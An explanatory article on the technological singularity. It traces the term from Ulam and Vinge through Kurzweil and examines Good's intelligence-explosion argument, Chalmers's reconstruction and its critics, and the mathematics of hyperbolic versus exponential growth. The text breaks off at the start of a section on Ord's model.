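# The technological singularity and its smaller, nearer-term versions

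## What the word "singularity" has meant

The technological singularity is a proposed point or period when machine intelligence drives technological change beyond what people can predict or control. Writers have applied the word "singularity" to technology since the 1950s, at first without mentioning thinking machines, and they still disagree about what would happen and why.

Most current discussion assumes a sequence of events. Developers first build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Forecasters define that threshold very differently, so a predicted date for AGI is hard to interpret without the definition used. Since designing AI is itself intellectual work, AI systems could help to build more capable successors, which would help to build the next ones. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. If it runs fast enough, it produces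 an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence. The explosion might end in superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all fields. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and authors call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. The sequence is a hypothesis, and the loop could start before AGI arrives or fail to start afterwards.

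### A word from mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. The usual example is 1/x. Its value is 1 at x = 1, 10 at x = 0.1, and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero. At x = 0 it has no value, because no number multiplied by zero gives 1. Someone who followed the curve from the right and guessed what came after zero would be badly wrong, because the values just past zero are enormous and negative.

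In physics, a singularity lies at the centre of a black hole. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry, the whole mass is squeezed into an infinitesimal volume there in theoretical models, and the equations stop giving meaningful results. The event horizon is a separate boundary around the centre. Not even light escapes from inside it, so an outside observer cannot see what happens there.

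People who borrowed the word drew on both its mathematical and physical meanings. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who did most to spread it, explained the analogy in his conference slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*. From mathematics he took the idea of a place where some regularity is lost, adding that nothing there need become infinite. (The graph of |x|, for example, has a sharp corner at zero but is finite everywhere.) From physics he took the idea of a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. The common objection that nothing physical can grow to infinity therefore doesn't apply to Vinge's version. It has more force against anyone who predicts a date from hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity at a finite time.

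### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technology is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) memoir of his friend, a mathematician who worked on early computers and died in 1957. In one sentence, Ulam described a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in the form we know. Ulam gave no date or mechanism and did not mention machine intelligence. His wording does not make clear which of the two men came up with the word.

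Von Neumann gave his reasons for expecting a break in a magazine essay, *Can We Survive Technology* (1955), published two years before his death. He argued that technology had been speeding up for two centuries, but that human reaction times and habits fix how long most activities take. People had therefore used faster technology to cover larger areas rather than to finish the same jobs sooner, and political and economic units had grown to match. By 1955 this expansion was reaching the limits of the earth's size, and nuclear weapons could decide a war in less time than anyone would need to devise a defence. He thought the crisis would probably develop far beyond earlier patterns by 1980, and that nobody could say how it would end. If his conversation with Ulam ran along the same lines, which is a guess, then the "singularity" of 1958 referred to the crisis that accelerating technology causes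 on a finite and badly organised planet.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave the singularity a different cause. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled that he first said "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and then wrote a 900-word piece for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. That piece predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He presented this partly as a problem for novelists like himself. To set a story more than a century ahead, they needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

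The black hole in that passage has led some readers to trace the word entirely to physics. Amnon Eden takes this view in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), a report for a London think tank called the Sapience Project. It fits Vinge's article well enough, but it is less plausible for Ulam's 1958 article. Ulam was writing for the American Mathematical Society's bulletin, and "essential singularity" is a mathematical term for a singular point near which a function behaves so erratically that it does not even tend to infinity. On the next page he compared von Neumann's political forecasting to "analytic continuation", the technique of extending a function beyond the region where it is first known. Singularities can obstruct such an extension.

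The 1993 essay, written for a NASA symposium, gives Vinge's fullest account of what would happen. He listed four ways of getting to greater-than-human intelligence: a computer that is superhumanly intelligent, a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, an interface so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Once such an intelligence drives progress, progress goes much faster, and one of the things it produces is still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter time scale. (I. J. Good, a British statistician, had made much the same argument in 1965, and Vinge quoted him at length.)

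Vinge used an analogy with evolution to convey how large the change would be. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests solutions in the real world. Humans can test solutions in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such tests at much higher speeds would be as far from us as we are from the lower animals. He described the change as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The analogy makes a large change plausible if the machines arrive, but it gives no way to calculate how large or how quick the change would be.

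Vinge took von Neumann to be thinking of continued ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He expected that in a world without a singularity, hardware improvement would level off because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work needed to continue it. People would be left with very powerful machines that never "woke up", though he thought they might well regard this period as a golden age.

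Vinge's 2005 slides add a distinction, still in use, between soft and hard takeoffs. In a soft takeoff, the transition takes years, and people may argue over when it began and ended. In a hard takeoff, it takes a very short time, perhaps less than 100 hours, and has no obvious precursors. Vinge was hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one, which he compared to an avalanche or an earthquake.

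Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, gave the word its other popular meaning in his book *The Singularity Is Near*. In the first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), he defined the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He attributes this to exponential growth, in which a quantity repeatedly multiplies by a constant. Kurzweil thinks any evolutionary process grows this way because each stage uses the products of the last one to make the next, and he counts technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He illustrates exponential growth with a lake where the lily pads double in number every few days. They cover less than 1 per cent of the water for months, but seven doublings later (a factor of 128) they cover all of it.

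Kurzweil's models assume that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Ten doublings multiply the rate by 1,024, which is the basis for his claim that the twenty-first century would bring roughly a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth, or on the order of 20,000 years' worth at the rate of the year 2000. The claim depends on the assumed doubling, and progress in general has no agreed unit for checking it.

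Kurzweil differs from Vinge in two further ways. He expects the curve to stay finite and to look vertical only to people who have not enhanced themselves. He also expects people to merge with their technology, so that no distinction between human and machine remains and nobody is left outside, unable to understand what is happening. Like Vinge, he claimed von Neumann as a forerunner. He read Ulam's sentence as an observation about exponential growth, but this goes further than the text, since Ulam wrote "ever accelerating" and did not specify a type of curve.

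### Three claims under one name

By the mid-2000s, someone who said the singularity was coming could mean several different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, sorted these meanings into three schools in a short post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). For each school he stated a modest core claim and a strong claim that goes much further.

The *accelerating change* school, where he placed Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, which can be used to predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive. Vinge's *event horizon* school holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that the future will become different in kind once technology improves on human intelligence. Its strong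 claim is that the future past that point is absolutely unpredictable, because nobody can predict what a smarter mind would do without being that smart. For example, predicting the chess computer Deep Blue's moves would require playing at its level. The *intelligence explosion* school, to which he assigned Good and himself, holds that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before it runs into physical limits.

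One of these can be true while another is false. If chips keep doubling in power for thirty years but human engineers think up every new design, change accelerates without an intelligence explosion, because no machine contributes to the next machine. There could also be an event horizon without accelerating change. Technology might advance at a constant pace until biologists learn to raise children far more intelligent than anyone now alive, and people today could hardly say what those children would go on to do.

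A hypothetical program illustrates the remaining pair. It improves itself within months from ordinary competence to far beyond any human, and its designers have managed to fix its aim on proving theorems. The explosion has happened, but outsiders can still forecast one important result, that there will be a great many theorems. On a smaller scale, a weak chess player cannot predict Deep Blue's next move but can predict quite safely who will win. The strong event-horizon claim seems to merge predicting actions with predicting outcomes, but outcomes remain predictable across a large gap in intelligence, at least when the aim is known.

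Yudkowsky thought that the three schools' core claims support one another but that their strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecast for the year 2099 that extends Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The forecast conflicts with the strong event horizon claim because it tries to outguess a superhuman mind. It also conflicts with the strong intelligence explosion claim, under which progress would by then run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and would have outpaced the old trend. Evidence that computing has followed a smooth trend for decades therefore supports only one school, though people regularly cite it for all three.

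### Eden's three components

Eden approached the same confusion by looking for what the accounts share. He organised conference sessions on the subject in 2009 and 2010, then co-edited a volume of essays in which critics answered each contributor. Before the first session, he had already found that accounts disagreed on whether the singularity was an event or a period, and on whether the superior minds would be machines or enhanced humans. He still concluded that every careful account of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence.

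Acceleration means a rising rate of growth in some quantity, which depending on the author may be intelligence, computations per second for a fixed price, economic output, or the shrinking gaps between historical milestones. Discontinuity means a turning point in human history beyond which we cannot foresee events, just as we cannot see inside an event horizon. Superintelligence, for Eden, means minds so much more intelligent than ours that measures such as IQ are no longer informative.

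The formula is useful, but it fits the history less well than Eden suggests. Ulam's sentence, which Eden treats as the canonical statement of discontinuity, does not mention superintelligence. Kurzweil's curve is steep enough to look like a break but is in fact continuous. Eden also allows the discontinuity to last anywhere from a few hours to several decades, and a change spread over decades is difficult to tell from rapid growth. It probably makes more sense to treat the three components as matters of degree than as strict requirements.

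Eden gives the example of the physicist Eric Chaisson, who by Eden's account accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence, but sees no reason to think its arrival more important than earlier steps towards complexity in the history of the cosmos. Chaisson keeps two of the three components and almost eliminates the third, the break with the past. Proponents of a smaller singularity also weaken one or more of the three. The acceleration may last a couple of years and then fade, the break may be confined to a single field such as software, or the machines may be no cleverer than good human researchers but very numerous.

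## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Good's argument takes up three sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), a long paper that is mostly about meaning, memory and the brain. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

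He said that last claim holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", in the wording printed in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* Many later writers stop quoting Good just before this condition. It affects whether people could safely stop inventing, but not whether the explosion would happen, since on Good's reasoning a disobedient machine could design successors as well as an obedient one. The condition is also a little circular, because people would need some control over the machine before they could rely on its advice about control.

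The inference also has a gap. Good compared the machine with individual people, but no individual designs a modern computer. The first ultraintelligent machine would build on the work of thousands of researchers and engineers, and a machine could outdo each of them without outdoing all of them together. Running many copies of it might close the gap. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, notes that in 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff discussed a rapidly growing population of artificial researchers. But running many copies takes a large supply of computers, which Good doesn't mention in his three sentences.

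### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers rewrote the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step they reject. He used three labels. "AI", in his special sense, is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, which he puts at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

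1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Together these premises imply that superintelligence will arrive before too long. Chalmers qualifies each premise and the conclusion with "absent defeaters". He also sets generous time limits, taking "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

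A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a ban on the research would count. The definition has to be this narrow because, if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence, the conclusion that superintelligence will arrive unless there are defeaters would be true by definition.

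Chalmers thinks that if anything prevents an intelligence explosion, it will most likely be motivation: people or machines could continue but choose not to. When he raised this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they mostly thought the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first. Machines might also decline to create successors, perhaps because their designers made them that way. Good's docile machine could therefore make the explosion safe, but it could also stop it at the first machine by obeying an instruction to design nothing.

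### Reaching the human level and passing it

Chalmers defends the first premise mainly by appealing to brain emulation, which means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the result would be AI. He also argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce intelligence much faster.

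Some older objections to AI also apply to Good's argument. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose denied that any computational machine could emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that an artificial system could use whatever physical processes the brain uses, and need not be a conventional computer. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that a perfect emulation might still lack a mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) similarly argue that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences.

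The evolutionary argument is weaker. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence might evolve extremely rarely, and that the only beings able to wonder about it would live where it had evolved. Its appearance on Earth would then be little evidence of how hard it is to produce. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers accepted that such doubts make the evolutionary argument secondary and that his case rests mainly on emulation.

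The two critics who have written most directly against runaway growth do not dispute this premise. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) went further and predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. Both think superhuman AI could arrive without an intelligence explosion.

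For Chalmers, the move from AI to AI+ depends on how people built the human-level system. He calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Neither is emulation, since a more faithful copy of a brain would not be more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks more promising, because developers who had reached human-level AI could then improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

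Walsh objects to this claim about machine learning. He argues that being able to do a task is different from being able to improve at it. By 2016 deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition and computer vision, largely through bigger data sets and neural networks. But no speech recogniser had improved deep learning, and people had worked hard for every advance in the algorithms. He makes the same point about humans, who find it much easier to learn a particular task than to get better at learning in general.

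Chalmers already answered part of this objection in his 2010 paper, where he shows that the argument doesn't need general intelligence. It needs only some capacity, which he calls G, that lets systems with more of it create systems with even more. One of his candidates is programming ability. Walsh's speech recognisers don't program, so their failure to improve deep learning is weak evidence about systems that do. Walsh's objection is still a good one against anyone who infers research ability from high scores on unrelated tasks.

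Replacing intelligence with G has a drawback, however, because an explosion in G matters to most people only if other capacities they care about rise with it. Chalmers finds this more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy, and he considers the extent of such correlations an open question. For example, programming ability could improve greatly while the ability to make peace or run a hospital stayed roughly the same.

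Walsh also asks why human-level intelligence should be special. Intelligence ranges widely, from cockroaches to mice to humans, and it varies among people. He asks whether runaway growth would start at the level of the average person or of the cleverest who ever lived. Copernicus and Darwin both showed that humans are less special than they had supposed, and he expects people to learn the same from AI. Proponents answer that only humans can design new intelligence. Walsh thinks this assumes the point in dispute, that human intelligence is enough to start the process.

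Chalmers can accept much of this. His argument doesn't require a natural threshold at the human level, and he notes that a less intelligent system could in principle start the process if it could improve itself. Humans matter because they are the clearest known case of a system that might create AI+. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) counters Walsh differently, by pointing to "unprecedented opportunities for quick development". Walsh allows that some tipping point may exist, so the disagreement is mostly over whether anyone has good reason to place it near the human level.

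Another objection is that thinking faster is not the same as being more intelligent. Walsh borrows an image from Vinge to argue that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Good was aware of this problem. In a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, he supposed that computer pulses might become a million times faster than the brain's, but still thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel", doing a great many things at once. Chalmers also refuses to count speed as intelligence, but he asks his critics to imagine a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. The dog is a poor comparison for that case because the geniuses already had the ability that is being sped up.

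### Whether intelligence compounds

Suppose that people have built AI+. Chalmers places the designers and their creations in a series, AI0, AI1, AI2 and so on, in which each system's intelligence exceeds its creator's by at least a fixed amount, δ (delta), which can be a ratio. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, the series reaches that level in seven generations if intelligence doubles each time, and in 49 if it grows by 10 per cent.

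According to Chalmers, the most crucial assumption in the argument is what he calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Without it, intelligence could level off even if every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would. For example, if a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, intelligence never rises by more than about 21 per cent in total.

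Walsh thinks AI systems have usually behaved more like the shrinking series, with easy gains at first and great difficulty later. He adds the idea of a "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. As scientists understand a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. If the problems get harder faster than the machines get better, even exponential improvement in the machines may not be enough.

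The AI researcher Drew McDermott had already pointed out that exponentially shrinking gains converge on a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such gains, since each system must exceed its creator by at least δ. He is right about the logic, but a definition can't guarantee that a series of systems with gains that large will exist. The dispute is therefore still about whether the proportionality thesis is true.

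A teacter in an audience at Berkeley offered Chalmers a parody that shows the same gap. In the parody, a superteacher is a teacher who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Teaching teachers is one such activity, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects one. A teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't reliably produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the capacity of the pupils' brains limits progress anyway. Someone who accepts Good's argument but rejects this one needs a reason to think that machine design is different.

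Chalmers argues briefly that a 10 per cent increase in intelligence-related capacities would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to gains well above 10 per cent in the next generation. His example is Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than an average person but designed a computer, while the average person would design nothing of importance. Chalmers also argues that designers can see a promising design some distance away and leap to it instead of improving systems in small steps, which makes them less likely to get stuck.

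Thorstad has two good objections to the Turing example. First, it comes from a single moment at the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it can't show that large gains would continue through many rounds of self-improvement. Second, it conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. The designs are also the best evidence of how large the difference in design ability was, so it is odd to call that difference small.

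Chalmers could defend a more modest version of the thesis, in which it holds only within some class of systems and only for as many generations as superintelligence requires. This version doesn't require infinite growth, but at 10 per cent per generation it must still account for 49 successful generations, and one example from the 1930s and 1940s is little evidence for that. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had focused on it. The argument therefore depends most on the step from AI+ to AI++, which has the least direct evidence.

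### Bostrom's ratio

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom replaced the series of machines with a rate. In the form that Thorstad quotes:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit from its current level. If a project has 100 researchers and each unit takes 10 researcher-years, intelligence rises by 10 units a year. If AI doubles the project's effective effort and the difficulty stays the same, the rate doubles to 20 units a year. But if the next units take 40 researcher-years each, the rate falls to 5 despite the doubled effort.

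This is more useful than a yes-or-no answer about proportionality, because it allows for better designers speeding progress while harder problems slow it. Bostrom supposed that optimisation power rises in proportion to the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. To get hyperbolic growth, he assumed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent needs half as much effort for each further unit of intelligence. According to Thorstad, intelligence in that model doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and would reach infinity at 18 months.

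Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. The first successful brain emulation might be easy to streamline. An AI could absorb the contents of the Library of Congress, or run on more hardware. AI might also be missing only a single software insight, or might reach a point where general reasoning takes over from narrower methods. Thorstad finds the first three plausible but sees no reason to think they would sustain an explosion. He says the last two restate the hope for an explosion and give no evidence that it will happen.

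Bostrom cited Moore's law and software progress as evidence that recalcitrance falls. If capacity doubles every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, each added unit of capacity must take less effort as capacity grows. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant. He cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity in semiconductors fell about eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Manufacturers kept up the pace by using far more labour and capital. Thorstad also argues that hardware capacity is a poor measure of intelligence. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

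The semiconductor figure weakens Bostrom's model less than Thorstad suggests. It measures the effort needed for each doubling, whereas recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts rise about three-million-fold over those 43 years. The last doubling therefore added roughly one and a half million times as many transistors as the first, for about eighteen times the effort, so recalcitrance per transistor fell greatly. If intelligence grew in proportion to transistors, and design effort grew with intelligence, Bostrom's model would still produce faster-than-exponential growth.

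Thorstad's point about measurement is therefore the stronger one. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues showing that exponential increases in computing power went with roughly linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. If intelligence likewise rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of hardware, the effort per unit of intelligence rose eighteen-fold in the semiconductor case, and Bostrom's model gives slowing growth.

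Both sides know that the argument depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers concedes that an argument that succeeds on one measure will almost certainly fail on a logarithmic version of it. Chess ratings are already logarithmic, since every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's expected odds by ten. A linear rise in rating is thus an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously right for intelligence. A measure of how much a system contributes to designing the next one would settle the matter.

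### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad argues that research generally gets harder as it goes on, and compares it to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. He sees no reason to expect AI research to be an exception, and using machines as researchers would not replenish the supply of easy discoveries.

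Chalmers replies that limited gains in intelligence could still combine with large gains in speed, and that a growing population of machine researchers would add to the effect. The semiconductor record gives this some support. Research effort grew eighteen-fold over 43 years, or only about 7 per cent a year, and that was enough to offset falling research productivity and keep chips improving exponentially. A software workforce might grow faster, provided it has enough computers to run on. How quickly AI software research gets harder is a separate empirical question.

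Thorstad's objection concerns growth over many orders of magnitude, where even a small decline in productivity compounds into a large one. He allows that diminishing productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A brief burst of progress could therefore survive his objection even though a full intelligence explosion would not.

His bottleneck objection has a similar limit. If people can speed up the steps that take nine-tenths of a process's time but not the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Building chip factories and power stations, for example, is hard to rush. Chalmers expects that more intelligent systems would keep finding new and better methods, which might avoid some bottlenecks, though he has no proof that they would avoid them all. A tenfold increase in the speed of research would still be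 extraordinary, and the calculation doesn't account for improvements in the quality of ideas.

Physical limits are a harder objection to answer, because every growth process eventually meets them. Thorstad points to transistors only about ten times the width of an atom, circuits that overheat, and factories that cost billions of dollars. Walsh adds that intelligence itself may have limits, and that there is little reason to assume they lie far above the human level. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the maximum. He also expects foreseeable energy supplies to last through many generations of AI+. *AGI Safety Literature Review* cites Bostrom's claim that a machine might think up to a million times faster than a person. These replies make it plausible that intelligence can exceed the human level, but they don't show how far beyond it a self-improving system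 could get.

Walsh's last objection comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Some problems are so hard that even exponentially better computers would make little progress on them, and no computer can solve undecidable problems. Walsh concedes that much of this theory concerns worst cases, and that AI often uses approximate methods. Chalmers's answer to a related argument also applies here. Even if human minds are no more than ordinary computers, that class of machine includes mice, apes and Einstein, so theoretical limits on the class still allow large differences in intelligence.

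In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Roman Yampolskiy (2017) examined all six of Walsh's arguments and reached similar conclusions, but gave more weight to the possibility of a singularity. He had raised much the same objections a year before Walsh did. That the two researchers leaned in different directions after considering nearly the same objections suggests that those objections do little to settle whether a singularity will happen.

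### No date and no speed

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later abandoned. All three relied on some version of the same feedback loop, but their dates came from other sources, such as hardware trends, so changing the dates would not affect the argument. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over a half.

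How fast an explosion would be also depends on assumptions that Good's argument doesn't supply. Chalmers describes a version in which human-level machines design new processors and take two years of subjective time to double their speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, though physical limits would stop the process sooner. If each doubling instead requires twice as much thought as the one before, the extra speed cancels the extra difficulty, and every doubling takes two calendar years.

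Thorstad calculates that intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow to count as the explosion that most proponents describe. At 2 per cent a year, the same growth would take almost 350 years. Chalmers asks only for superintelligence within decades of AI+, so twenty years could be fast enough for him. Bostrom thought it highly likely that the transition would take anywhere from minutes to a few years. Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence applies much more strongly to Bostrom's timetable than to Chalmers's, although both start from Good's three sentences.

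## Which growth curves are singularities

Good's feedback loop could produce several kinds of growth, and only some of them would reach infinity at a finite date. One equation covers the simplest cases:

dI/dt = k · I^(1+e)

Here I is machine intelligence on some numerical scale, and dI/dt is the speed at which it rises. The constant k sets the pace. The number e measures how far intelligence speeds up its own growth beyond simple proportion. (It has nothing to do with the mathematical constant 2.718, which goes by the same letter.)

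### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

With e = 0, intelligence grows in proportion to its current level, so the growth is exponential. If k is 1 per year and intelligence starts at I0 = 1, it reaches 2.7 after one year, 7.4 after two and about 22,000 after ten. Every doubling takes a little over eight months. Intelligence is still finite on every date, so the curve has no singularity.

With e above 0, doubling intelligence more than doubles its speed of growth. Moving every I to one side of the equation and integrating gives

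1/I^e = 1/I0^e − e·k·t

The right-hand side falls in a straight line as time passes, and it reaches zero at

t = 1/(e·k·I0^e)

As 1/I^e approaches zero, I grows without limit. The growth is therefore hyperbolic, with a vertical asymptote at that date, a line that the curve approaches ever more steeply and never crosses.

With k still at 1 per year and I0 at 1, the formula puts the asymptote for e = 0.5 at 1/0.5, or two years. Intelligence reaches 4 after one year, 16 after eighteen months, and 10,000 about a week before the two years are up. For e = 0.1, the asymptote comes after ten years. That curve is hard to tell from an exponential at first, reaching 2.9 after one year compared with 2.7 for the exponential. After five years it reaches 1,024 compared with 148, and after nine years ten billion compared with about 8,100.

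For e = 0.5, each doubling takes 29 per cent less time than the one before, and for e = 0.1 about 7 per cent less, so in both cases infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Chalmers's example of machines that keep doubling their own speed corresponds to e = 1, where each doubling takes half as long as the last.

### Weak and strong singularities

Machine intelligence can surpass human intelligence without its growth curve having a vertical asymptote. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong singularity, in which it approaches infinity in finite time.

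His basic model contains both a weak and a strong singularity. He uses processor performance as a proxy for machine intelligence, assumes it doubles every eighteen months, and starts human intelligence 100 times higher. While people do the engineering, growth is exponential, and the machines catch up after about ten years, which is the weak singularity. They then take over the engineering, so their growth rate rises with their own intelligence (e = 1). The asymptote, which is the strong singularity, follows 2.2 years later.

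Kendiukhov offers these figures only as an illustration, and processor speed is a crude stand-in for intelligence. If the human lead were 1,000 instead of 100, both dates would be about five years later. The model is still useful because its weak singularity occurs under ordinary exponential growth, with people doing all the work. Linear growth would also get there eventually. A forecast that machines will soon surpass people is therefore not evidence of hyperbolic growth.

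Kendiukhov thinks Good anticipated the strong definition, but nothing in Good's argument requires infinity.

### Where the condition r above 1 comes from

Economists arrive at much the same equation from a theory of research. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed a model of how technology grows when ideas become harder to find. Applied to AI, it reads

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work and poor coordination, so that twice as many researchers working at once get less than twice as much done. The exponent β (beta) is above 0 and accounts for the easiest ideas being found first. With a fixed number of researchers, technology in this model grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones attributed the steady growth of modern economies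 to a growing population, which supplied more researchers.

AI changes the model by making research labour depend on technology. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the derivation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing, and let C be the stock of computing devoted to research. If AI does all the research, then L = C·A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

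dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the opening equation with e = λ − β. An asymptote requires λ to be greater than β, or in other words λ/β to be greater than 1. That ratio is the returns to research, r: the number of times software efficiency doubles when the cumulative research effort behind it doubles, provided that effort grows steadily. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at exactly the same point.)

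When efficiency doubles, the artificial workforce doubles and does research 2^λ times as fast, but the next doubling needs 2^β times as much research. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.5 and each doubling takes 16 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling took one year, the asymptote would be a little over six years from the start. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.75, then r is 0.67, each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the last, and growth continues indefinitely at a declining rate. At r = 1, each doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential.

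Whether r exceeds 1 for AI software has to be measured. The derivation also assumes that labour is the only constraint on research. Ord points out that, because A measures efficiency, the model describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the artificial researchers could also try to make their successors more intelligent.

### Faster than exponential, without an asymptote

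In these models, all growth that is faster than exponential runs into an asymptote. Ord argues that this result comes from one modelling choice, which is to write the feedback as a power of A. He replaces the power with an arbitrary function:

dA/dt = f(A)

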